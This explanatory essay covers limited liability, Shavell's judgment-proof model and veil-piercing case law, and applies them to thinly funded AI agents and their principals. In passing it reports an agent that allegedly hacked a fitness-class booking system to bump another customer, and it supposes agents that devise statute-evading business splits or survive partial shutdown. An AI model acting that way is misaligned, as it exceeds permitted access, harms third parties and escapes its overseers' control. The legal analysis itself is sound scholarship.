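# Subsidiaries, shell companies and empty pockets as a model for AI delegation

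## Why a defendant who cannot pay takes too little care

A company is a legal person, so it can own property, sign contracts, borrow money and be sued in its own name. Its owners usually have limited liability, which means that if the company cannot pay its debts, they lose only what they put into it. This rule lets thousands of strangers pool their savings in one venture. It also lets an owner put a dangerous activity into a company with very few assets, so that someone the activity injures can win in court and still collect almost nothing. Lawyers call a defendant judgment-proof when it has too few reachable assets to pay the damages a court would award.

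Businesses have long used subsidiaries (companies owned by another company) and shells (companies with hardly any property or trade of their own) to limit their liability, and courts and legislatures have long tried to hold the people behind them responsible. The same problem now arises with AI agents, which are AI systems that make payments, enter contracts or take other actions with little human supervision. An agent's principal, the person or firm it acts for, may be rich while the agent's account is nearly empty. How far the corporate experience applies to AI agents depends on some older law and economics.

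### Separate pools of property

Hansmann and Kraakman (2000), in *The Essential Role of Organizational Law*, reduce legal personality to two attributes: someone with authority to commit the firm to contracts, and a pool of property that creditors can claim if the firm breaks them. A woman who runs a shop under her own name has both, since she can sign for herself and her creditors can claim everything she owns. A company gets both from the law, and its pool is separate from its owners' property. Hansmann and Kraakman call this division of property into pools, each with its own creditors, asset partitioning. Ricks (2016), in *Organizational Law As Commitment Device*, describes their account as the dominant view among business law scholars of what organizational law is for.

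The partition has two halves. Entity shielding protects the company's property from its owners' personal creditors. If a small shareholder in a delivery firm gambles away her savings, the casino can take her shares but it cannot tow away the vans, because the firm's own creditors come first there. Owner shielding works in the opposite direction, and it is what people usually mean by limited liability: the firm's creditors can take the vans but not the shareholder's house. (Hansmann and Kraakman's own names for the two are "affirmative" and "defensive" partitioning.)

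They regard entity shielding as the more essential half because it would be impractical to create by contract. Each owner would have to get the consent of every personal creditor. Owner shielding is easier to create by contract, and English businesses did so before Parliament made limited liability generally available in 1855. By 1844 England had nearly a thousand joint stock companies, some with thousands of shareholders. Many put clauses in their contracts that waived the other side's claims on shareholders' personal wealth, and the courts came to enforce these clauses. But a clause binds only those who sign it, so only a statute can shield the owners from claims by strangers, such as a pedestrian run over by a company's wagon.

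A group of companies can use the same partition internally, often for ordinary, legitimate reasons. Hansmann and Kraakman imagine a business that owns both hotels and oil fields. A linen supplier can judge whether a hotel chain is sound but knows nothing about oil. If the hotels sit in their own subsidiary, the supplier can ignore the oil and offer better terms. Open Casebook's *Limited Liability* (2024), a teaching text for American law students, describes a less innocent use, in which a bicycle maker that also wants to sell rocket-powered bicycles does so through a separate corporation, so that a catastrophe there cannot bankrupt the rest of the business.

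Limited liability protects people as investors but not from liability for their own acts, and this limit will matter a good deal for AI. Under Delaware's corporate statute, stockholders are not liable for the corporation's debts, but they remain liable "by reason of their own conduct or acts". An employee who injures somebody at work is likewise personally liable, and the company is liable too. The company's liability is called vicarious liability because it is for a wrong that someone else commits on its behalf.

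### Who gets paid for bearing the risk

*Limited Liability and the Corporation* (Easterbrook and Fischel, 1985) gives the standard defence of limited liability. Shareholders who can lose only their stake need not watch the managers closely. They also need not monitor their fellow shareholders' wealth, as they would if wealthy owners had to cover the debts of poor ones. Since the holder's wealth no longer matters, a share is worth the same to everybody and trades at one price, and a bidder can buy up a badly run firm and replace its managers. Investors can also spread their savings over many firms, whereas under unlimited liability each extra holding would put their personal assets at further risk. Managers whose investors have spread their risk can accept a risky project with a good expected return, which owners facing ruin would veto.

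When a company fails, somebody still bears the loss. Easterbrook and Fischel reply that lenders, employees and suppliers take that risk knowingly and charge for it. A bank that expects to lose one loan in ten completely must charge about 15.6% interest to earn as much as it would from a safe bond paying 4%. If that rate is too high, the firm can offer collateral or promise not to take certain risks, or its owner can sign a personal guarantee, which lenders to small companies commonly require. Some creditors are intermediate cases, such as a supplier who sells a firm one chair on thirty days' credit without investigating its balance sheet, but a lender who goes unpaid has generally already charged for that risk.

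A tort victim here means a person harmed by someone they had no chance to bargain with over the risk, such as a pedestrian or the neighbour of a chemical works. Unlike a lender, the victim has received nothing in advance for bearing that risk. Easterbrook and Fischel concede that this is "a real cost of limited liability", but argue that insurance reduces it. Managers cannot spread their careers across many firms as investors spread their money, so they fear bankruptcy and want the firm to be insured, sometimes for more than it is worth. The insurer then charges the firm for the risk, as a lender would.

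The argument depends on a human manager with something to lose, and Easterbrook and Fischel recognize that a subsidiary's managers may have little to lose. They often work for the parent as well and keep their jobs if the subsidiary fails. The parent can give the subsidiary minimal capital, take the profits in good years, let it go bankrupt after a disaster and start another with the same people. Limited liability also has smaller benefits in this case, because a subsidiary has one shareholder, no traded shares and no takeover bids, and making the parent pay puts no individual's savings at risk beyond what they invested in the parent.

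Hansmann and Kraakman go further in their 2000 article, calling limited liability toward tort victims "a doctrine of very dubious efficiency" because victims have no say in what kind of legal entity injures them. Their 1991 paper, *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts*, had already proposed making shareholders liable for unpaid tort damages in proportion to their holdings, so someone with 5% of the stock would pay 5% of the shortfall. California applied a proportional rule to all corporate debts from 1849 to 1931. Hansmann and Kraakman grant that the merits depend on facts that are hard to establish, and put the burden of proof on those who defend the present rule.

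Easterbrook and Fischel would point out that limited liability has survived even though owners are free to accept more liability by contract. Owners of large firms do not do so, which suggests that the rule is worth having. This is good evidence about the people who make the contracts, but poor evidence about victims, who never take part in them. The two pairs of scholars disagree mainly about large public companies. They hold similar views about a thinly funded company with a single owner, which is the kind an AI agent's principal would be likely to use.

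### Shavell's model

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, worked out what an inability to pay does to behaviour. An injurer chooses a level of care, x, measured by what it costs. More care lowers the probability of an accident, p(x), though each further unit lowers it by less. An accident causes harm H, and the injurer has assets A. The best level of care for injurer and victims taken together is the one that makes this sum smallest:

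x + p(x) · H

No court can extract more than the injurer has, however. Under strict liability, the rule that an injurer pays for every accident it causes, an injurer who cares only about average outcomes will therefore minimise a different sum:

x + p(x) · min(A, H)

If an injurer's assets (A) are at least as large as the harm (H), it would pay for all of the harm, so self-interest produces the right amount of care. If A is smaller than H, the injurer treats the accident as costing only A and spends too little on safety. Below some level of assets, it takes no care at all. In Shavell's example, a person with $30,000 who faces liability of $100,000 behaves exactly as if the liability were $30,000. A defendant is therefore judgment-proof in Shavell's sense whenever the harm exceeds its assets, even if it has some money.

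Under the negligence rule, the injurer pays only if it took less than due care, which Shavell assumes courts set at the best level. Taking due care therefore brings a bigger reward than the same effort would under strict liability, because it removes liability altogether instead of only making a payout less likely.

Suppose, using round numbers that are not Shavell's, that a firm has a 10% chance each year of causing a $10 million accident, and that spending $300,000 on care cuts the chance to 2%. The care is worthwhile because it prevents $800,000 of expected harm. Under strict liability, care saves the firm 8% of what it stands to lose, so it takes care only if its assets exceed $3.75 million ($300,000 divided by 8%). Under negligence, a firm that takes care owes nothing, so it saves the full 10% and the threshold falls to $3 million.

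| Firm's assets | Expected cost without care | With care, strict liability | With care, negligence | What the firm does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $100,000 | $320,000 | $300,000 | No care under either rule |
| $3.5 million | $350,000 | $370,000 | $300,000 | Care under negligence only |
| $5 million | $500,000 | $400,000 | $300,000 | Care under both rules |
| $10 million | $1,000,000 | $500,000 | $300,000 | Care under both rules |

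Suppose the owner of the $10 million firm divides it into ten companies, each with $1 million and a tenth of the work. Each company has a 1% chance of causing the $10 million accident and could cut that to 0.2% by spending $30,000 on care. Under strict liability, the care would save the company 0.8% of $1 million, or $8,000. Under negligence, it would save $10,000. Care now costs the company more than it saves under either rule, although nobody has become poorer and the work is just as dangerous.

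Under strict liability, the division benefits the owner at the victims' expense. Before it, the owner bore $500,000 a year, $300,000 for care and $200,000 in expected damages, and victims could recover in full. Afterwards, the owner bears $100,000 a year, while expected harm rises to $1 million and victims recover a tenth of it. The owner gains $400,000 a year and the victims lose $900,000, a net loss of $500,000.

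The arithmetic leaves out the cost of dividing the firm and the chance that courts will disregard the separation between the ten companies. Small pools of property go bankrupt more often than large ones, which costs money, and courts sometimes hold an owner liable for a company's debts despite limited liability, which is called veil piercing. Shavell also treats care as effort that costs the injurer no money. A later paper, *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, finds that if care does cost money, the ranking of the two rules reverses, and strict liability produces more care than negligence. The ranking does not reverse in the example above. Victims cannot collect money already spent on care, so the strict-liability threshold falls to $3.675 million, while the negligence threshold stays at $3 million.

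An owner can also shrink A without forming a new company. In American bankruptcies, secured lenders are paid before tort victims, so a firm with $10 million of property and $9 million of secured loans has about $1 million left for victims. Hansmann and Kraakman's 1991 article describes a second method for harms that take decades to appear, in which the owner closes the firm and distributes its property to shareholders before anyone falls ill. State law typically lets victims pursue the former shareholders for only three to five years after that. In the model, A is the amount victims can collect when they sue, which may be much less than what the firm appears to own.

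### Too much risky business and too little insurance

Shavell's second result is that a firm that cannot pay for the harm it causes is also too willing to run a risky business in the first place. Run carefully, the business in the example costs $500,000 a year in care and expected harm, so it is worth running only if it yields more than that. A firm with $1 million that takes on the whole business will skip the care and expect to lose $100,000. It will therefore go ahead for a yield of $150,000, even though it causes $1 million of expected harm. The negligence rule does not fix this, and it can lead rich firms to do too much of the risky activity as well, because a firm that takes due care pays nothing for the accidents that still happen.

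The third result is that a firm has less reason to insure against harm it could not pay for. Full cover for the careful version of the business would cost the $1 million firm $200,000 a year at a fair price. Nine-tenths of that premium would cover the $9 million of damages that the firm could never have paid anyway, so that part would benefit only the victims. Shavell shows that under strict liability a risk-neutral injurer with assets below H buys no cover, and that a risk-averse one buys none until its assets pass a critical level. Easterbrook and Fischel argue that managers who fear the firm's failure give it a reason to insure. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the incentive to insure is weak unless someone inside the firm has that fear.

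When a cautious injurer buys insurance, the effect on safety depends on which precautions the insurer can observe. An insurer that can check for safety devices will lower the premium of a firm that fits them, which leads the firm to take efficient care. But insurance weakens a firm's reason to train its operators if the insurer cannot tell how well they are trained. Laws that compel firms to insure have the same problem. Other laws instead require firms to hold a minimum amount of assets. Shavell (2005) notes in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* that either kind of requirement can keep firms with little money out of an activity.

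Shavell's 1986 list of remedies also includes safety regulation and extending liability to anyone who controls the injurer and can pay. The last remedy is criminal punishment, because a person with nothing to lose in civil court may still fear prison.

### An AI agent in the place of the subsidiary

That last remedy has no obvious counterpart for software. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt 2026) describes agents as systems that take an open-ended goal, make a plan and carry it out with outside tools under limited human oversight. OpenAI released its first agent, Operator, in January 2025. It could order groceries and book flights by clicking and typing on websites. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own machine, appeared a year later. *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* (Li 2026) reports that it could read email, manage calendars, deploy code and execute commands on the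 computer. Agents can also start other agents and, with some human help, form companies.

AI agents' access to money is growing but patchy. In September 2026 the payments company Ant International introduced a business account from which agents can move money within set permissions, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Are Getting Their Own Bank Accounts* (2026). CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* (2026) reported that banks in the United States had found customers' personal agents already active in the customers' accounts. In October, big banks decided that outside agents may view a customer's accounts but may not move money on their own, according to PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026). At the end of 2026, an agent therefore spends mostly money that its principal has chosen to make available to it.

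It can do harm well beyond that sum. The known examples are still small. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* describes an Australian who asked his agent for a place in a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and bumped somebody else out. An employee who did that would be personally liable, and might worry about losing their job or getting a criminal record. Kolt doubts that the incentives, monitoring and enforcement usually used to keep human agents in line will work on systems that act at great speed and scale and whose decisions people cannot interpret. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) see a more basic obstacle in working out which AI did the harm. AIs have no bodies, they can copy, split and merge, and what looks like one agent is often an ensemble of instances running on several models. Shutting down one copy may leave the others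 running. Pearson argues in *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents* that money changes behaviour only for an entity that has something to lose and will be around to lose it.

Suppose a principal hands a risky task to an AI agent, or to a company that an agent runs. The agent or company has few assets, and no court can punish the agent as it could punish a person. Only the principal is left to weigh care against loss when deciding how much to spend on testing the agent, restricting its permissions and supervising it. If victims can reach only the assets the agent or company holds, the principal is in the position of a parent with a $1 million subsidiary, and Shavell's three results should follow: too little care, too many risky tasks and too little insurance. Kolt discusses a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. Through a company holding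 $100,000, that user would risk at most $100,000, however much the agent harmed other people. Easterbrook and Fischel's reason for expecting firms to insure also doesn't apply, since an AI manager has no career to protect.

Unlike a subsidiary, an AI agent is not by itself a legal person, which weakens the analogy. Someone who runs an agent without forming a company risks all their own property, like a sole trader. Protection from claims has to come from a company set up around the agent, from the principal being impossible to find, or from the liability rule itself. Negligence is the general default in the United States, according to the legal publication Lawfare, so a victim must show that the agent's developer or user failed to act as a reasonable person would. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts are unlikely to hold AI makers strictly liable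 under current law if they see AI as socially useful. In Shavell's model, an injurer with few assets has more reason to take care under negligence than under strict liability, but only because everyone knows what due care is, and those norms are still forming for AI agents. A principal who meets the standard owes nothing for the accidents that still happen, however many agents it runs.

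## A taxi fleet split into ten companies: when courts reach the owner

In 1962 a taxi ran down John Walkovszky in New York City and severely injured him. The taxi belonged to Seon Cab Corporation, which owned only one other cab. William Carlton held stock in Seon and in nine other companies with two cabs each. Puri (2023), in *Commentary on Walkovszky v. Carlton*, describes him as one of a group that owned all ten. Each cab apparently carried only the $10,000 of liability insurance that New York required. Walkovszky alleged that the ten companies operated as one business, with shared financing, supplies, repairs, employees and garages. He sued the companies and their shareholders, whom he accused of splitting up the fleet to defraud the public.

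Carlton asked for dismissal before trial, arguing that he would owe nothing even if the allegations were true. A trial judge agreed in 1964. The Appellate Division, New York's intermediate court, revived the claim in *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1965). In November 1966 the state's highest court, the Court of Appeals, dismissed it again by five votes to two, but let Walkovszky rewrite his complaint. Open Casebook reprints the majority opinion and the dissent.

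### Whose money pays

Judge Fuld, writing for the majority, began from the premise that people may form a company specifically to escape personal liability. Courts disregard the company only "to prevent fraud or to achieve equity". He then separated two accusations that Walkovszky had combined. The first was that Seon was part of a larger taxi business, in which case all ten companies should pay, but not their shareholders. Lawyers call this enterprise liability. The second was that Seon was a "dummy" through which Carlton carried on his personal business. Only the second would make Carlton pay, and Walkovszky had given no details to support it, such as Carlton moving his own money in and out of the companies whenever it suited him.

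A plaintiff can also reach a richer defendant through agency, which does not depend on owning shares. In *Mangan*, an older New York case that Fuld discussed, a firm called Terminal held no stock in the company whose cab had hurt the plaintiff. But Terminal's name was on the taxis, and Terminal serviced, repaired and dispatched them. The court held Terminal liable because the cab companies were carrying on Terminal's business for it, much as an employee would. Fuld treated agency as the principle behind piercing and enterprise liability too, but the three lead to different pools of money. Suppose a court awarded Walkovszky $150,000 and each cab was worth $2,000 after its mortgage (both figures are invented).

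| Route | What the victim has to prove | Who pays | Most the victim can collect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim against Seon alone | The driver was negligent | Seon and its insurer | $14,000 |
| Enterprise liability | The ten companies ran as one business | All ten companies and Seon's insurer | $50,000 |
| Veil piercing | Carlton abused the company form | Carlton | $150,000, if he has it |
| Agency | Seon was carrying on someone else's business under their control | That person or firm | $150,000, if they have it |

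The insurance on the other eighteen cabs adds nothing, since it would not cover an accident that didn't involve them. Enterprise liability lets the victim reach the assets of all ten companies, but this helps little if the owners have emptied them. If the owners mortgage every cab to its full value and withdraw the takings each week, the victim can collect little more than Seon's $10,000 policy.

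Fuld had two further reasons for not holding Carlton personally liable. First, Walkovszky would have had no claim on the shareholders if a single company had owned all twenty cabs, so splitting the cabs among ten companies should not give him one. Second, thousands of New York drivers each owned one cab through a company with the minimum insurance. If a company's lack of assets were enough to make Carlton liable, those drivers would be liable too. Fuld wrote that if the $10,000 minimum was too low, the legislature should raise it.

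Judge Keating, dissenting with one colleague, thought thin assets could be enough to make an owner personally liable. He said the owners had deliberately kept the companies short of capital from the start and had drained out the income ever since, although a fleet on the streets 24 hours a day was bound to injure people. He cited a California case about a girl who drowned in a public pool. The company running the pool had leased it and never owned anything substantial, and the court reasoned that an organiser who provides trifling capital for such a risk can be personally liable. Keating also disagreed with the majority about the insurance statute. He thought the legislature wanted victims of penniless drivers to get at least something, and assumed that anyone with real wealth would buy more cover to protect it. Under Shavell's model, that assumption failed here because the owners' wealth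 was already out of reach, so they had no need to protect it with more insurance.

Keating's proposed rule was fairly narrow. It would have made shareholders personally liable if they took part in running a business that serves the public and its starting capital could not meet liabilities certain to arise in the ordinary course of business. It excused owners if the business earned too little to buy more insurance, or if its capital was adequate at first but dwindled in bad times. These exceptions would have protected many of the single-cab drivers Fuld worried about.

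Walkovszky rewrote his complaint to allege that Carlton and the others were running the fleet "in their individual capacities". The New York Appellate Division's *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1968) held that this was enough. Judge Rabin dissented because he saw only conclusions with no facts behind them. The New York Court of Appeals' *Walkovsky v. Carlton* (1968) affirmed in a single paragraph, which Fuld and Keating both joined, and noted that Walkovszky still had to prove his allegations at trial. The cabs, the insurance and the injury were the same as in 1966, but the accusation about how the owners behaved had changed.

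### The American test and a narrower English one

American courts word the piercing test in many ways, but most versions have two parts. The owner must have controlled the company so completely that it was independent only in form, and must have used it to commit a fraud or some other injustice. For control, courts look for skipped formalities, missing records, an owner who treats the company's bank account as their own, and too little capital for the company's work. Open Casebook explains that courts measure capital when the owner forms the company or substantially expands it, because a shortage at any other time may only mean that business is bad. The injustice can also be a crime or the evasion of a statute. Texas once barred companies from selling certain goods on both Saturday and Sunday. When one shopkeeper formed a second company to run the same shop on Sundays, with the same staff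 and a different sign, the court disregarded the second company.

Courts need more than proof of control to hold someone liable for a company's obligations. In *Freeman v. Complex Computing* (1997), a software developer named Jason Glazier held no shares or office in the company that sold his software, but he alone could sign on its bank account and he had an option to buy all its stock for $2,000. The trial court concluded that "to all intents and purposes" he was the company. The appeals court agreed that he controlled it, but sent the case back to determine whether he had used that control to commit a wrong.

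In two other cases, the outcome depended largely on whether the owners had kept their companies' affairs separate from their own. In South Dakota, a drunk driver hit Kenny and Peggy Baatz on their motorcycle. She lost a leg and he lost most of a foot. They sued the bar that had allegedly served the driver, which had no insurance for such claims, and tried to reach the family that owned it. Edmond Neuroth, the company's president, testified that the family had incorporated "as a shield against individual liability". In 1990 the state's supreme court declined to hold the owners liable because they had kept the bar's affairs separate and the Baatzes had not shown why its capital was inadequate for a bar. In the other case, a Mr Coley owed the satellite broadcaster DIRECTV money under a court judgment and held property through several companies. The companies paid his mortgage and car loans,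 and when a lawyer asked him to account for the money he answered, "I can't explain that." A federal appeals court, applying Delaware law, let DIRECTV take one company's property for Coley's own debt. Lawyers call this reverse piercing because it overrides entity shielding instead of owner shielding. The court required mingled affairs and some overall injustice, but not actual fraud, and it found the injustice in four years of non-payment.

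An English court would have handled the mingling differently. In the UK Supreme Court's *Prest v Petrodel Resources Limited and others* (2013), Yasmin Prest sought £17.5 million from her former husband Michael, an oil trader. Seven of the properties she wanted were in his companies' names. The trial judge found that he used the companies as a "money box", with no independent directors. One director appears to have been the couple's cleaner. These facts would have been strong evidence of control in an American court, but the British judges declined to pierce the corporate veil. Under their test, a court may do so only when someone deliberately evades an existing legal obligation, or frustrates its enforcement, by putting a company they control in the way. Michael Prest had not used the companies to evade any obligation to his wife. She got the properties anyway, because the court inferred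 that the companies held them on trust for him.

Lord Sumption, who gave the leading judgment, wanted to keep the word "piercing" for the rare true exception. The UK Supreme Court noted that a controller may be liable as the company's agent or as a joint wrongdoer without the court disregarding the company. Lord Sumption also distinguished what he called concealment, in which a court identifies the real actors behind a company. IndiaCorpLaw's *Petrodel v Prest* (2013) quotes his view that a company's presence "will not deter the courts from identifying them". Some other judges left room for a slightly wider test.

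Carlton would almost certainly have been safe under the English rule, because he owed Walkovszky nothing when the cab companies were formed and so had no existing obligation to evade. The same is true of anyone who sets up a thinly funded company before it harms a stranger, which is the case that matters most for AI agents.

### What the studies of decided cases can show

Robert Thompson's *Piercing the Corporate Veil* (1991) examined about 1,600 reported American decisions and found that courts pierced the veil in roughly 40% of them. The rate was about 42% in contract cases and 31% in tort cases, which is odd, since tort victims never had a chance to bargain over the risk. Peter Oh's *Veil-Piercing* (2010) covered 2,908 decisions and found an overall rate of just under half. It counted fraud claims separately and found that courts pierced somewhat more often in tort than in contract, so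 Thompson's result may be partly due to how he sorted the cases. According to Open Casebook, no court has ever pierced the veil of a publicly listed company.

Later work tried to establish the reasons. Jonathan Macey and Joshua Mitts (2014) read and classified 1,000 opinions by hand, then trained a simple text-classifying program on them and ran it on 8,380 more. They concluded that three aims explain the decisions: enforcing a statute or regulation, preventing fraud by shareholders, and protecting the values of bankruptcy law. Thin capital and neglected formalities were not on their list. Oh and Douglas Barnard repeated the exercise with newer tools, described in *Humans, Machines, and the Corporate Veil* on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. They classified 1,000 opinions themselves, combined the older method with a large language model, and applied the result to 16,202 further opinions. Unlike Macey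 and Mitts, they found that capital and formalities were both important, and that combinations of words and phrases mattered more than any single factor. They estimate that their own hand classifications were about 90% accurate.

Their result fits the traditional doctrine, but it concerns the words judges use. A judge who has decided to pierce the corporate veil for some other reason will naturally mention any shortage of capital in the record, so readers cannot tell from the text how the same judge would have ruled if the company had been well funded.

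A bigger problem with the rates is that none of these studies measured how often courts combine companies after an accident, which is what an owner's behaviour depends on. Take the earlier example of a $10 million firm divided into ten companies, each deciding whether to spend $30,000 on care. That care saves the owner only $8,000 if courts never combine the companies, but $80,000 (0.8% of $10 million) if they always do. The owner breaks even when courts combine the companies after about 31% of accidents.

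A published rate of 40% covers only claims that ended in a written decision, so it doesn't show that owners pay often enough to clear that bar. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 victims go unpaid. Eighty never sue the owner because their lawyers expect to lose or to collect nothing, ten settle, and ten get a ruling, of whom four win. The published rate is 40%, but the owner loses in court after 4% of the accidents. Even if every settlement paid in full, the owner would pay after only 14%. The published rate could also understate how often owners pay, if those with bad cases settle quickly and leave weaker claims to reach a judge. The rate might not rise if courts became more willing to pierce, because victims would then bring weaker claims. Walkovszky's case would be hard to count because he lost in 1966 and won in 1968, and neither ruling decided whether Carlton had to pay.

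### The same factors when software runs the company

According to the blog Banapana (2026), an AI agent called Luna was told only to open a store and turn a profit. It advertised jobs, interviewed applicants by phone, hired two people and chose the stock. The day after the shop opened in April, it botched the staff schedule and had to contact everyone to find cover. Suppose a company with $5,000 owns a shop like this, its agent orders a batch of faulty heaters, and one of them burns down a customer's house. The customer's lawyer would want to hold the person who started the agent personally liable.

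Formalities will not help courts much, because an agent can write minutes and resolutions in seconds and never miss an annual filing. They were useful evidence partly because they took effort, and careless or dishonest owners often skipped them. Missing paperwork would still count against the owner, but courts could no longer rely on complete records to distinguish a serious business from one set up to shield its owner from liability.

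Much the same applies to mingled money. An agent would have kept the accounts that Coley could not explain. It could also empty the company legally, or nearly so, by declaring a properly recorded dividend whenever cash built up. Keating complained of this kind of draining, which good books do not prevent. Mingling still counts against an owner who overrides the agent to pay a personal bill. Complete records make that owner easier to catch, provided the victim can get them and the owner has not set them to delete themselves.

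Control is harder to apply, because a court could plausibly see an owner who gives no daily orders in two ways. It might find no domination, since the owner never interferes, or total domination, since the owner chose the agent, wrote its instructions and can replace it at any time, and nobody else in the company has a mind of their own. *Freeman* gives some support to the second view, because Glazier's practical power counted for more than his lack of any title. But on that view nearly every single-owner company run by an agent is dominated, well funded or not. Neither view separates responsible owners from the others. The first also discourages oversight, because an owner who checks the agent's work every day creates evidence of control, while one who ignores it stays safe. Kanojia, in *Fiduciary Black Boxes*, would encourage oversight by presuming directors negligent when an AI system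 does something that would breach a human officer's duties, unless they can show proper controls and risk analysis. Shareholders would keep their limited liability. But officers owe those duties mainly to the company and its shareholders, so it is unclear how much this would help the customer with the burnt house.

Fraud still matters when the agent lies to a supplier about the company's funds. A lender can also check the records to see whether the company was already insolvent when it borrowed. Neither test helps a stranger who did not rely on anything the company told them. Evasion of a statute remains a good test when the owner's instructions reveal the purpose, such as an order to split the business so that each part stays below a licensing threshold. It works less well if the agent comes up with that plan by itself while pursuing profit, because no human intended the evasion. The English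 rule, which requires deliberate evasion, would be especially hard to satisfy in that case.

Capital is different because it does not depend on anyone's state of mind or on who gave which order. A court can compare what the company held, including insurance, with the harm its business could foreseeably do. The same comparison drives behaviour in Shavell's model. Good records make it easy to establish what the company held. Better minutes cannot make $5,000 adequate for selling heaters, but an agent can buy insurance, which the law should encourage. So as the other factors become less useful for telling companies apart, capital matters more.

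Courts would have to adapt their test of a company's capital in at least one respect. They look at capital when a company starts or substantially expands, but an agent could move from greeting cards to heaters in an afternoon without anybody deciding that the business had changed. A court would need to treat the move as the expansion and ask how much capital the company had that day.

The second half of the comparison is harder. Insurers know roughly how many people a fleet of twenty taxis will injure in a year, so Keating's standard of liabilities "certain to arise" was workable. Nobody has comparable figures for an agent running a shop, and the Baatzes lost partly because they could not show how much capital a bar needs. An insurer's quote would be useful evidence where one exists. A statutory minimum would give courts a number, but under Fuld's reasoning it would also protect every owner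 who met it, even if it were as inadequate as New York's $10,000.

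## Chemical plants in small subsidiaries: does limited liability cause more harm?

Edmond Neuroth testified that his family had incorporated its bar as a shield, but few owners are that frank. Most give other reasons for setting up a company, and many are genuine. Researchers therefore have to use indirect evidence to judge whether firms restructure to escape liability, and whether doing so leads to more harm.

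Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, studied dangers that take years to make people ill, such as a carcinogen in a factory. The damages can be enormous, so a firm has a strong reason to avoid paying them. The long delay gives it time to outsource the dangerous step to a small company that may have closed by the time anyone sues. Between 1967 and 1980, many small corporations entered hazardous industries. Ringleb and Wiggins linked this to changes in liability rules in the early 1970s that exposed firms to more claims, and inferred that large firms were shedding their long-term risks.

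This inference is weak because it rests on a count of small companies, not on a record of large firms handing work over. A small company can also win dangerous work by charging less, since it can go bankrupt instead of paying for an accident and so needs to set less money aside. The large firm then loses business without having planned to escape liability. Victims are equally badly off either way, but only a handover shows firms changing their structure on purpose. Small firms may also have multiplied for reasons unrelated to lawsuits.

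Alberini and Austin (2002), in *Accidents Waiting to Happen*, compared American states, some of which made polluters strictly liable earlier than others. They found that strict liability reduced the number and severity of accidental releases, once they allowed for the possibility that pollution influences which states adopt it. They thought small firms might have specialised in riskier processes because they were partly sheltered from liability. But the number of small firms had not necessarily grown in response to strict liability, which counts against Ringleb and Wiggins's reading.

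Lee and Bansal (2024), in *Sweeping it under the rug*, examined 7,400 sites belonging to the 67 largest American chemical groups and found the most polluting activities in the lower layers, in subsidiaries of subsidiaries. One extra layer was associated with 39% higher toxic emissions, according to Ivey Business School's *New study suggests chemical companies are hiding their pollution* (2024). Lee and Bansal think groups do this to protect the parent from regulators. It could also happen by accident, since a group that buys an old, dirty plant often buys the company that owns it and leaves that company in place as a subsidiary. A change in the law that affected some parents more than others can help separate these explanations, and a US Supreme Court decision in 1998 made such a change.

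### The drums at Muskegon

Ott Chemical began making chemicals near Muskegon, Michigan, in 1957 and polluted the soil and groundwater there. In 1965 a much larger company, CPC International, set up a subsidiary to buy the business and kept its managers on. The subsidiary went on polluting. CPC sold it in 1972, the buyer went bankrupt in 1977, and state officials then found thousands of leaking and even exploding drums of waste on the site.

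The cleanup would cost tens of millions of dollars. Under a 1980 statute usually called Superfund, the "owner or operator" of a polluted site has to pay, even if the site has closed. By the time the federal government sued in 1989, both Ott companies were defunct, so it pursued CPC, later renamed Bestfoods. The trial judge held CPC liable because it had owned the whole subsidiary, chosen its board and put its own people in senior posts. An appeals court disagreed by seven votes to six.

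The Supreme Court unanimously rejected both courts' reasoning in *United States v. Bestfoods*. Justice Souter's opinion, which FindLaw reprints, leaves two ways to make a parent pay. One is to pierce the veil, which presents the same difficulties that Walkovszky met. The other is to show that the parent itself operated the plant, by managing or directing either work specifically related to the waste or decisions about complying with environmental rules. Ownership is irrelevant to the second way, and Souter remarked that even a saboteur who sneaked in at night to discharge poison would be an operator.

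Controlling a subsidiary is therefore not enough to make a parent directly liable. A parent can monitor its subsidiary's performance, supervise its finances and set general policies without becoming an operator. Its directors can also sit on the subsidiary's board, and courts will presume that they are wearing their "subsidiary hats" when they act there. Direct liability arises when someone acting for the parent manages the plant in ways that are "eccentric under accepted norms of parental oversight". At Muskegon, the person most likely to have done so was G.R.D. Williams, CPC's environmental affairs director. He held no post in the subsidiary, but the trial judge had found that he issued directives on how it should answer regulators. The Supreme Court sent the case back to have his role examined more closely.

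Under this second route, it doesn't matter how well the parent funded its subsidiary. A footnote in the opinion quotes the example of a parent that respects every formality and funds its subsidiary properly, but is liable as an operator because it supervises the subsidiary's waste disposal every day. A parent that leaves its subsidiary penniless but has no role in waste disposal is liable only if a court pierces the veil.

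### What parents did after the ruling

Before *Bestfoods* in 1998, whether a parent was liable for its subsidiary's pollution depended on where the plant stood. Three of the regional federal appeals courts, called circuits, held a parent liable if it had the power to control the subsidiary, whether or not it used that power. Four more held it liable if it ran the subsidiary's affairs. *Bestfoods* gave parents much better protection in those seven circuits and changed less in the rest, which already required veil piercing.

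Akey and Appel (2021), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, used this as a natural experiment. Their data came from the Toxics Release Inventory, in which American plants report their emissions of each listed chemical to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The sample covered 6,953 parents from 1994 to 2003, with an average of 2.8 plants each. In their main tests, they compared plants in the seven circuits with plants elsewhere that had the same parent, and with plants that used the same chemical. These comparisons cancel out the effects of a parent cutting costs everywhere or a chemical falling out of use.

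Ground pollution, Superfund's main target, rose by an estimated 5% to 9% in the seven circuits relative to the others over the five years after the ruling. For plants with publicly traded parents, the increase was about 17%. Plants without a parent showed no increase, as one would expect, because they had no parent for the ruling to protect. The rise was concentrated in subsidiaries that were slow to pay their bills, which is also expected, since a parent's protection matters only if the subsidiary cannot pay for its own cleanup.

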